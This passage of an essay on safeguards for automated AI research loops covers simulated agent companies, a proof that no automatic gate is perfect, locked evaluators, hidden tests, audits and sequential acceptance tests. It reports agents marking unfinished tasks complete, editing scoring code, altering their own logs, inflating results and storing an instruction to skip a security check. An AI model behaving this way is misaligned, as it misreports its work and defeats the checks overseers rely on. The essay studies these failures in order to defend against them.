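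It is less certain that the Red Team caused the paralysis, because the cautious company also stored different lessons from the others. All fifteen of its lessons were about how to test an idea rather than about technology or market structure. Its departments also kept separate memories, which the departments in the two other runs with the same model did not. To isolate the Red Team's effect, Ghosh would have to repeat the run without it and change nothing else.

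Hindsight is another difficulty, because the models already knew which technologies had succeeded. In every run, scores were higher in later historical periods, but this may reflect greater knowledge of recent history rather than learning, since the judge also found more signs of hindsight in the higher-scoring periods. The judge was the same model as the players in every run, and the models in later runs had probably seen records from the first.

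The second experiment gave the ability to find faults and the power to stop work to different agents. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online retailer whose agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A quality engineer could discover that a batch of products was defective, but only the supply-chain agent could put the batch on hold. The two handed work to each other 1,299 times, far more often than any other pair that excluded the chief executive.

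Zeng and colleagues then gave the company ten kinds of business problem, each in two runs of eight simulated weeks. In 11 of the 20 runs, an agent proposed the right action and the chief executive approved it. In four others, the company did part of what was needed. When one supplier shipped many defective products, the company audited the supplier and held stock but did not replace the supplier in either run.

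Some problems went unfixed after one agent passed them to another. In one case, the supply agent found 19 out-of-stock products still on sale and asked the demand agent to pause the listings. The demand agent sent detailed replies and marked the task complete without pausing any of them. Marshall's records had similarly listed the O-ring problem as closed while engineers were still looking for a fix. In another case, the division of work helped. The supply agent noticed that six in-stock products were off sale, and the demand agent, which had been working on other things, put them back on sale.

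These results don't show whether the separation did more harm than good, because Zeng and colleagues had no comparison company in which the quality engineer could stop shipments. The researchers built the separation into the roles. The agents developed only their behavior under it, including the evasive replies, which nobody had instructed them to give.

The agents' stated standard of success also had a large effect. In one run, the researchers told three senior agents to tolerate early losses on advertising to gain later sales. The company spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and had $1,913 in gross profit after that expense. Without that guidance, an otherwise identical company spent about $50 and lost $7. This was a single pair of runs, but it suggests that an instruction can serve some of the purpose that bonuses and quarterly targets serve in a human company.

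Simulations can show that a failure is possible without human motives, which answers the strongest version of the skeptic's objection. They are much weaker evidence that AI agents fail for the same reasons as people. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about companies, and an agent titled chief executive may simply imitate the executives described in it. This distinction may not matter much to someone running a research loop, since an imitated failure can still ruin the results, but imitation would not be independent confirmation of the theory.

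MiniCorp's realism tests don't resolve this question either. They checked the simulated market, for example confirming that demand responded to price changes about as strongly as in published research. Zeng and colleagues also studied how work moved among the agents. Only 11 percent of 30,248 pieces of work came from an agent's own plan for the week. The rest was left over from the week before or came from a colleague. They consider this typical of real organizations but give no figures from a real company for comparison, and imitation could produce a similar pattern. Neither experiment contains a loop that modifies AI systems, so neither can show how often such a loop would freeze, ignore a warning or change its own standard.

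### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Automated loops, whether or not they resemble companies, face a mathematical limit on their gates, the programs that decide whether to accept a proposed change. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can do this for every possible candidate if it must always finish with an answer.

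Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone then proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on itself to find out whether the gate would accept it.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
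3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects this candidate. If the gate accepts it, the candidate scores 0 and is no better than the current program. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved decades ago guarantees that programs that can examine themselves in this way exist. Moser's team also provides a computer-checked version of the proof.

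Some obvious changes to the gate don't help. Suppose the gate makes random choices but is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. Another program could calculate how likely the gate is to accept each candidate and always choose the likelier verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof has ruled out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but it still exists. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a similar trap.

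Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't avoid the problem either. Moser and colleagues point out that one program can simulate a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator exchanging messages, so the same argument applies to the whole group.

A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything, but doing both is harder. Moser's team shows that a gate that requires proof, like the one in Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, can avoid false acceptances but will miss infinitely many real improvements.

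The theorem is about the worst case, so a gate could still judge 99 percent of realistic candidates correctly and be very useful. Real loops also limit how long the gate tests each candidate, which defeats this particular trap because a candidate that runs the entire gate inside itself will take too long and score 0. With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can reliably find an improvement if the list contains one. But "improvement" then means a higher score within the time limit, which may not be the kind of improvement people wanted.

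### A score that rises while the work gets worse

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates to show how far the time-limited score and the true score can diverge. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program fast on one task and breaks another. The gate counts only tasks the program solves in time, while the true score counts every task it solves.

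| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises with every update, so the gate accepts them all, but the true score falls by half. None of the updates is an attempt to trick the gate, and the criterion never changes.

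Keeping an original baseline exposed the growth in weapons costs, but it would not help here, because rescoring the first program would give 0 again and the later programs would still appear to be better. Looking for inflated scores would not help either, because the measured score is never higher than the true one. By the end the two are equal, so someone who checked only the final program would find the test accurate. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, because the first program would then solve ten tasks and the last only five.

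Something similar could happen in autoresearch if successive edits improved the five-minute result but made the model worse after longer training.

Moser's team chose the updates in this construction to make the two scores diverge. A real proposer could also find an update that makes one task faster without breaking another, and the gate would accept that too. Whether a loop gets worse therefore depends on which kind of update it tends to find, which the theorem does not address.

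Which score is right also depends on whether a slow answer is worth as much as a fast one, and someone has to decide that from outside the test. The true score in the example counts them equally. If an answer is useless after the deadline, as it might be in a system that controls a vehicle, the measured score is the right one and all five updates are real improvements.

The theorem doesn't cover human judgment, because a gate that consults a person is no longer a fixed program that works alone. That doesn't prove that people would do better, since human reviewers also run out of time. The construction also assumes that nobody periodically repeats the test with a longer limit. Moser and colleagues recommend these longer tests, but they leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to their schedule.

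## Which safeguards carry over to automated research

No automatic gate can judge every change correctly, so a research loop needs other safeguards. Human institutions have tried several, most of which rely on something that people have and software lacks, such as a reputation or a separate salary. To use one of these safeguards, the builders of a loop have to replace the missing part, usually by limiting what the agent can read or change. The replacement can be stronger than the original, because a tight schedule doesn't weaken a file permission.

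### Separate authority over the evaluator

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted safety officials to have their own funding and no responsibility for the schedule. Among people, this works if officials can refuse a launch without hurting their careers. In an automated research loop, the equivalent is a set of permissions. The official evaluator runs from a clean copy that the agent can't edit, and a person or program outside the loop decides which changes to keep. In early systems, the user made that decision. EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen et al., 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

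*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested a locked evaluator on agents that trained small classification models. The agents tried to edit the scoring code in about half of ordinary runs, although nobody had told them to. When the official score came from a clean outside copy of the code, none of those edits affected it. With the evaluator locked, the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer.

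The figure of one half includes every edit to the scoring code, whatever its purpose, and comes from agents running on small language models, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents would tamper. The benefit of the lock should carry over better because it depends more on permissions than on the agent's behavior. But the test did not include attacks on the operating system, and a more capable agent might find a way around the lock.

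Some companies already recommend this kind of separation to customers. Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to raise a score, advises users to keep the scoring logic in a file the model can't see and to verify that protected code hasn't changed. It also says a suspiciously fast run may mean the program contains a hard-coded answer.

An evaluator that the system can't modify can still receive false evidence, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine altered its own log, so the logging code needs the same protection. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that any change to an evaluator needs approval from an authority that the change can't modify or replace. It adds that using a second model doesn't guarantee independence. A person who approves every request wouldn't provide an independent check either.

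### Registering the criterion before the results

Clinical trial registration relies on outsiders comparing a paper with its dated plan, and on researchers not wanting to get caught, but often nobody checks. A loop can avoid that problem if its evaluator reads the criterion from the registered plan and scores nothing else. Nobody can then switch the outcome without changing the evaluator. The plan should also fix how many times the agent may run the experiment and which run counts, because agents in Epoch AI's test inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs.

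There is little evidence that preregistration helps in AI research. Chen's team made agents write down their methods and reasons before training, then froze the text. This shows that a loop can enforce preregistration, but not how much difference it makes.

Registration is also harder to define in a loop. A clinical trial can be registered before it has any results, but a loop usually has results from the round it just finished. If an agent has learned over fifty rounds that its programs are fast but inaccurate, it could register speed as the next criterion and appear to have chosen it in advance. To prevent this, someone outside the loop has to choose the criterion, or the loop has to use a new kind of test whose results the agent couldn't predict from earlier rounds.

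### Keeping the original baseline

Congress could keep a weapon's first cost estimate as a number, but an old score from a loop is much less useful unless someone can rerun the evaluation that produced it. The builders need to save the old system, the old judge, the test data and the time limits. They also need the same version of any language model involved, which may be impossible if they rent it and the provider retires it.

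These safeguards are worth the effort. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which graders became more permissive although the systems they graded had not improved. In another case, a model's code reviews became more favorable while the code got worse.

Gong and colleagues describe two comparisons that show whether the judge or the system has changed. Researchers can score the same saved system with the old and new judges to detect a change in the judge, and score successive systems with the same judge under the same conditions to detect a change in the system.

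Suppose a system answers 100 research questions, and the old judge gives it 60 points. Its successor gets 72 from a new judge, so the developers report a gain of 12. When they give the successor's answers to the old judge, it gets 63. The gain then splits as follows:

72 − 60 = (63 − 60) + (72 − 63) = 3 + 9

Only 3 of the 12 points come from the system. The other 9 come from the judge.

The developers could also give the old system's answers to the new judge, which can produce a different split. The table shows three possible results.

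| Old system's score from the new judge | Points from the system | Points from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 72 − 69 = 3 | 69 − 60 = 9 |
| 66 | 72 − 66 = 6 | 66 − 60 = 6 |
| 74 | 72 − 74 = −2 | 74 − 60 = 14 |

If the old system scores 69 under the new judge, both ways of splitting the gain agree. Suppose instead that the old judge accepted a correct answer only if it was in a table, and the new judge also accepts prose. If the old system gave 6 correct answers in prose and the new system gave 9, the old system could score 66 under the new judge. The new system's 3 additional prose answers are a real improvement that the old judge doesn't count, so they add points only when both the system and the judge change. Averaging the two splits would credit the system with 4.5 points, but that is only a convention, and publishing all four scores gives readers more information. If the old system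 scores 74 under the new judge, the reported gain hides a loss, because the new judge scores the new system lower than the old one.

The old judge is not a fair reference if it marks correct answers wrong, as it does here unless the users need tables. It is also of little use once systems approach its maximum score. Gong and colleagues note that a fixed reference loses coverage as new kinds of failure appear. If the loop chose the new system because of its score from the old judge, even the 3-point gain may include luck or gaming. With a better judge, the 6 points added to the old system's score are still a correction rather than progress, because the old system had already earned them.

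A three-point gain may also be noise. If the two systems' results differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gain is about 4.5 points with 100 questions. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 900 questions.

### Hidden tests

A school can keep an exam secret because each student normally takes it once. An automated research loop may take the same hidden test thousands of times and learn about the answers from its results, so its builders have to limit the detail in those results as well as access to the test file. An exact score on a 1,000-question test can reveal almost 10 bits of information about the answers, while "accept" or "reject" can reveal at most one. Returning only "accept" or "reject" slows the loop's learning of the answers, but people still eventually need to write new questions.

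Atinafu and Cohen's experiment shows that hiding the test data and locking the scorer prevent different attacks. Scripted attacks could still read the test data during training when only the scorer was locked, and could still change the score when only the data was hidden. Using both protections stopped the attacks in all 240 runs.

Hidden tests also make a practical difference to which changes survive, as the private scores in Weco's loop showed.

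An agent can work without any feedback from the hidden tests. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) describes a software agent that reads a bug report and writes its own tests. It keeps only the tests that fail on the unrepaired code, then uses them to guide the repair. The hidden tests evaluate only the finished repair. The agent's own tests can be wrong, so it may confidently submit a bad repair, but the hidden tests remain an independent measure of the result.

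Keeping a test secret doesn't make it thorough. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a coding agent's existing tests rejected only 25.3 percent of revisions that changed its behavior. Specially designed tests rejected 59.9 percent of these and wrongly rejected 4 percent of revisions that left its behavior unchanged.

### Outside audit

GAO could ask the Pentagon for records and explanations, and it had no stake in whether any weapons program succeeded. An auditor of a research loop needs similar independence, a log that the agent can't edit, and the power to get the loop stopped. The log should include rejected changes. In an example from Gong and colleagues, an agent makes two proposals, one leading to harmful actions in 10 percent of tests and the other in 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If the evaluator always chooses the riskier one, the accepted changes average 30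 percent, so selection adds 10 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the accepted changes couldn't tell whether the agent or the evaluator was responsible.

Auditors can also look for faults that no test measures. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who gave HyperAgents a contaminated benchmark. The rewriting agent responded by storing an instruction to skip a security check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Someone reading the stored instructions could have found this fault, which a rising score would not have revealed.

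AI auditors can read far more than people can, but the study of harness tampering did not establish their error rate on real changes. Adding auditors doesn't necessarily help, because agents in a group may follow the majority or defer to authority (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026). People who check a random sample also miss a lot. If one of 99 changes is bad, reading 20 of them gives only a 20 percent chance of finding it.

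### Set occasions for revision

A loop can schedule its revisions in advance, as an adaptive clinical trial does, so that a disappointing result alone doesn't prompt a change. The Red Queen system froze its judge between checkpoints, and Pu and colleagues describe another system, ImageRSI, that tests updates to its judge before using them. These systems show that scheduled revision is workable, but not that it produces better research than revising the judge at any time.

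The interval between reviews of the judge is hard to choose. At the pace of Weco's loop, nearly 90 decisions could rely on a faulty judge between weekly reviews. Reviewing the judge after every decision would allow a long series of small relaxations of the standard, as happened with NASA's O-rings. One solution is to let anyone stop the loop when they find a fault, but to allow changes to the judge only at a scheduled review. The loop would lose time, but nobody could use an emergency to loosen the standard.

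### Acceptance tests that allow constant checking

The O'Brien–Fleming rule lets researchers check a trial's results a planned number of times. But an automated loop may check its results after every question, with no planned end. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) offers a test for this case that works like a series of bets.

The current version and the proposed version answer the same questions. The test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the proposed version each time only one version is right. Wealth grows by half when the proposed version is right and falls by half when it is wrong. The loop accepts the change if wealth ever reaches 20.

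| New version right | Old version right | Wealth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | Keep testing |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Accept |
| 9 | 1 | 19.2 | Keep testing |
| 10 | 1 | 28.8 | Accept |
| 9 | 7 | 0.3 | Keep testing; reject if the questions run out |

A loop that keeps any change with a higher score would accept the version in the last row, since it won 9 to 7.

If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so average wealth can't rise above 1, however long the test runs. If more than 5 percent of useless changes reached a wealth of 20, stopping the bets on each of them there would give an average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. A useless change therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, no matter how often the loop checks.

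ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own prompts. In one experiment, a single change was known to help greatly. When the loop used the simple rule of keeping anything that scored higher, 30 to 42 percent of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. PACE accepted only the useful change and needed about 18 percent fewer evaluations. In another experiment, no large improvement was available. The simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one on average. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so the results support proper testing in general more than PACE in particular.

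The test can also refuse good changes. When ZayxShawn made the useful change smaller, PACE captured only 78 percent of the gain on average. The size of the bet matters a lot. Each win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.5, so a new version has to win about 63 percent of the disagreements to keep its wealth from shrinking in the long run. A version that wins 60 percent is better than the old one, but more testing will usually make it look worse.

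Smaller bets solve this problem but make the test longer. In the two-judge example, the successor gained 3 points under the old judge. If the two systems' results differ on a fifth of the questions, the successor wins 57.5 percent of the disagreements. The best bet would then be 15 percent of current wealth, and the test would typically need about 265 disagreements, or about 1,300 questions.

The 5 percent limit also applies to each change separately. If all 99 of the rewrites in Weco's run had been useless, a loop with this test could still have accepted about five of them. Sengupta's system instead divides one error allowance among all its formal tests. Test number k gets this share of the total:

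1 / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²)

The shares add up to 1 even if the tests go on forever. Sengupta uses a different statistical test, but the same shares would affect PACE as follows.

| Formal test | Share of a 5% allowance | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 13 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 21 |
| 100th | 0.0007% | 30 |

Large improvements could still pass late in a long run, but small ones would find it increasingly difficult.

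Sengupta's gate for changes to the harness was even stricter in practice, accepting none in its test on 52 software problems. The agent still solved 36 problems, compared with 29 in a control run that Sengupta describes as having the same configuration. A loop that kept whatever scored higher could have recorded a seven-problem improvement when nothing had changed. Sengupta's full system, which ran without this gate, solved 34, so its five-problem gain over the control could also be noise. Sengupta left the gate out because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system.

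The statistical guarantees may also fail inside a real loop, where Sengupta treats them as conjectures because the agent helps produce the data and the evaluator that will judge it. Another of Sengupta's gates checks whether a learned judge has moved away from a fixed reference. The reference in these runs was a neutral default, so the runs don't show whether the gate would keep a judge close to human preferences.

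Neither method can make up for questions that miss what matters. PACE can show that a new version does better on the test, but not that the test measures the right things.

### Borrowing from high-reliability organizations

Researchers attribute five principles to organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to apply these principles to teams of coding agents.

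| Principle | Among people | Suggestion for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Look for potential problems | Give the highest reward only when the whole program works |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust convenient explanations | Run code before committing a change |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watch what is happening on the front line | Have several agents examine critical code |
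| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to detect, contain and recover from errors | Assign one agent to find and fix bugs |
| Deference to expertise | Put knowledge above rank in a crisis | Let an agent refuse an unsafe order from the lead agent |

Xian and colleagues suggest this as a possible design and have not tested it. Some of their suggestions seem sound, such as running code before accepting it. Their first suggestion, rewarding the agent only for the final result, could backfire because it gives the agent a strong reason to game the final test.

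The principles also allow conflicting designs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) claims to follow the same five principles, but it interprets deference to expertise as combining the answers of several agents. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly knew more about the seals than the executives who overruled him. Combining everyone's opinions could have diluted his objection. Giving specialists a right to refuse would have protected it.

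The original theory has a weakness too, because it is based on organizations chosen for their excellent records and can't rule out that others followed the same principles and still had accidents. Xian and colleagues also warn against simply copying human structures, since agents can be inconsistent in their assigned roles, and having every agent watch for failures requires more capable agents.

A more modest approach is to borrow what aviation and nuclear power measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on both industries for properties such as consistent behavior and handing over decisions when appropriate. It argues that reliability needs its own evaluation because more capable agents are not automatically more reliable. For a research loop, that would mean checking how often the judge changes its verdict on the same answer, and whether it hands over the cases it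 tends to get wrong.

### The price in speed and lost improvements

Every safeguard slows the loop or blocks some changes that would have helped. Few experiments have measured either effect, and much of the table is therefore inferred from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Good changes it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authority | 25–31% longer runs in Atinafu and Cohen's test | Repairs to the evaluator that an agent could have made itself |
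| Registration | Fresh tests for new criteria | A better measure that someone thinks of halfway through |
| Original baseline | Four sets of scores instead of two | Improvements that the old judge can't see, if it has a veto |
| Hidden tests | Continual work on new questions | Improvements outside the test's coverage |
| Outside audit | Up to a day or so per change for a human reader | Harmless changes that look suspicious |
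| Set occasions | A wait until the next review | Urgent corrections to the judge |
| Acceptance tests | From 18% fewer evaluations in PACE to 90-minute rounds in Sengupta's system | Small improvements |

Locking the evaluator and saving old versions seem the most worthwhile safeguards, because neither needs to block many good changes. Strict acceptance tests are harder to justify when improvements are small and easy to reverse. They make more sense for changes to the evaluator, since a bad evaluator can distort every later decision.

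### One change of metric, from request to decision

Suppose the agent in the earlier example asks to switch from the judge that accepts only tables to the one that also accepts prose. The following protocol combines the safeguards. Experiments have tested some of its parts, but none discussed here tested the whole protocol.

| Step | What happens | Has anyone tested it in AI research? |
|---|---|---|
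| 1. Request | The agent submits the new judge, a reason and examples of the fault. The old judge stays in use. | Only proposed; clinical researchers amend trial plans in a similar way |
| 2. Freeze | An outside program stores both judges, the decision rule and the maximum number of cases. | Partly; loops have frozen judges and written plans |
| 3. Fresh cases | People grade up to 200 new answers from both systems. They don't know which system wrote an answer or what either judge decided. | Partly; the Red Queen system used existing human labels, not fresh grades of its own output |
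| 4. Acceptance test | The new judge wins a case if it agrees with the people and the old judge doesn't. It must reach a wealth of 20. | For changes to prompts, but not to judges |
| 5. Decision | Someone with no stake in the loop's score sees the graded cases, but not how either system scored overall. | Only proposed for human approval; the Red Queen system used a fixed rule |
| 6. Rescoring | The outside program scores both systems with both judges and publishes all four results. | Partly; the Red Queen system rescored old agents when it returned to them |
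| 7. Overlap | Both judges score the next 20 rounds, but only the new one guides the loop. | Only proposed; Gong and colleagues recommend overlapping comparisons |

The request arrives a few days before a scheduled review, so steps 2 to 4 can begin immediately. After 13 disagreements between the two judges, people have sided with the new judge 11 times and the old judge twice. Wealth reaches 1.5¹¹ × 0.5² = 21.6, and the test ends.

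The decision-maker still has to read the two cases that the new judge got wrong, because they might reveal a serious fault, such as accepting fluent prose that doesn't answer the question. The decision-maker also has to ask whether users need tables, because the number of correct answers can't show that. If both errors are minor and users are happy with prose, the decision-maker approves the change and records the reasons.

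The program publishes the overall scores only at this point. The old judge gives the two systems 60 and 63, and the new judge gives them 66 and 72. The developers report a gain of 3 points by the old standard and 6 by the new one. They never report the 12-point difference between 60 and 72 as progress, because those scores come from different judges. They compare future scores from the new judge with a baseline of 66, and they keep the original 60 on record with the judge that produced it.

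If the people had sided with the new judge 9 times and the old judge 7 times before the cases ran out, wealth would have ended at 0.3 and the request would have failed, even though the new judge might be slightly better. The agent could try again at the next review with fresh cases, but its requests would have to share one error allowance, as in Sengupta's system. If each request had its own 5 percent error allowance, an agent that submitted 20 useless judges could have up to a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approved.
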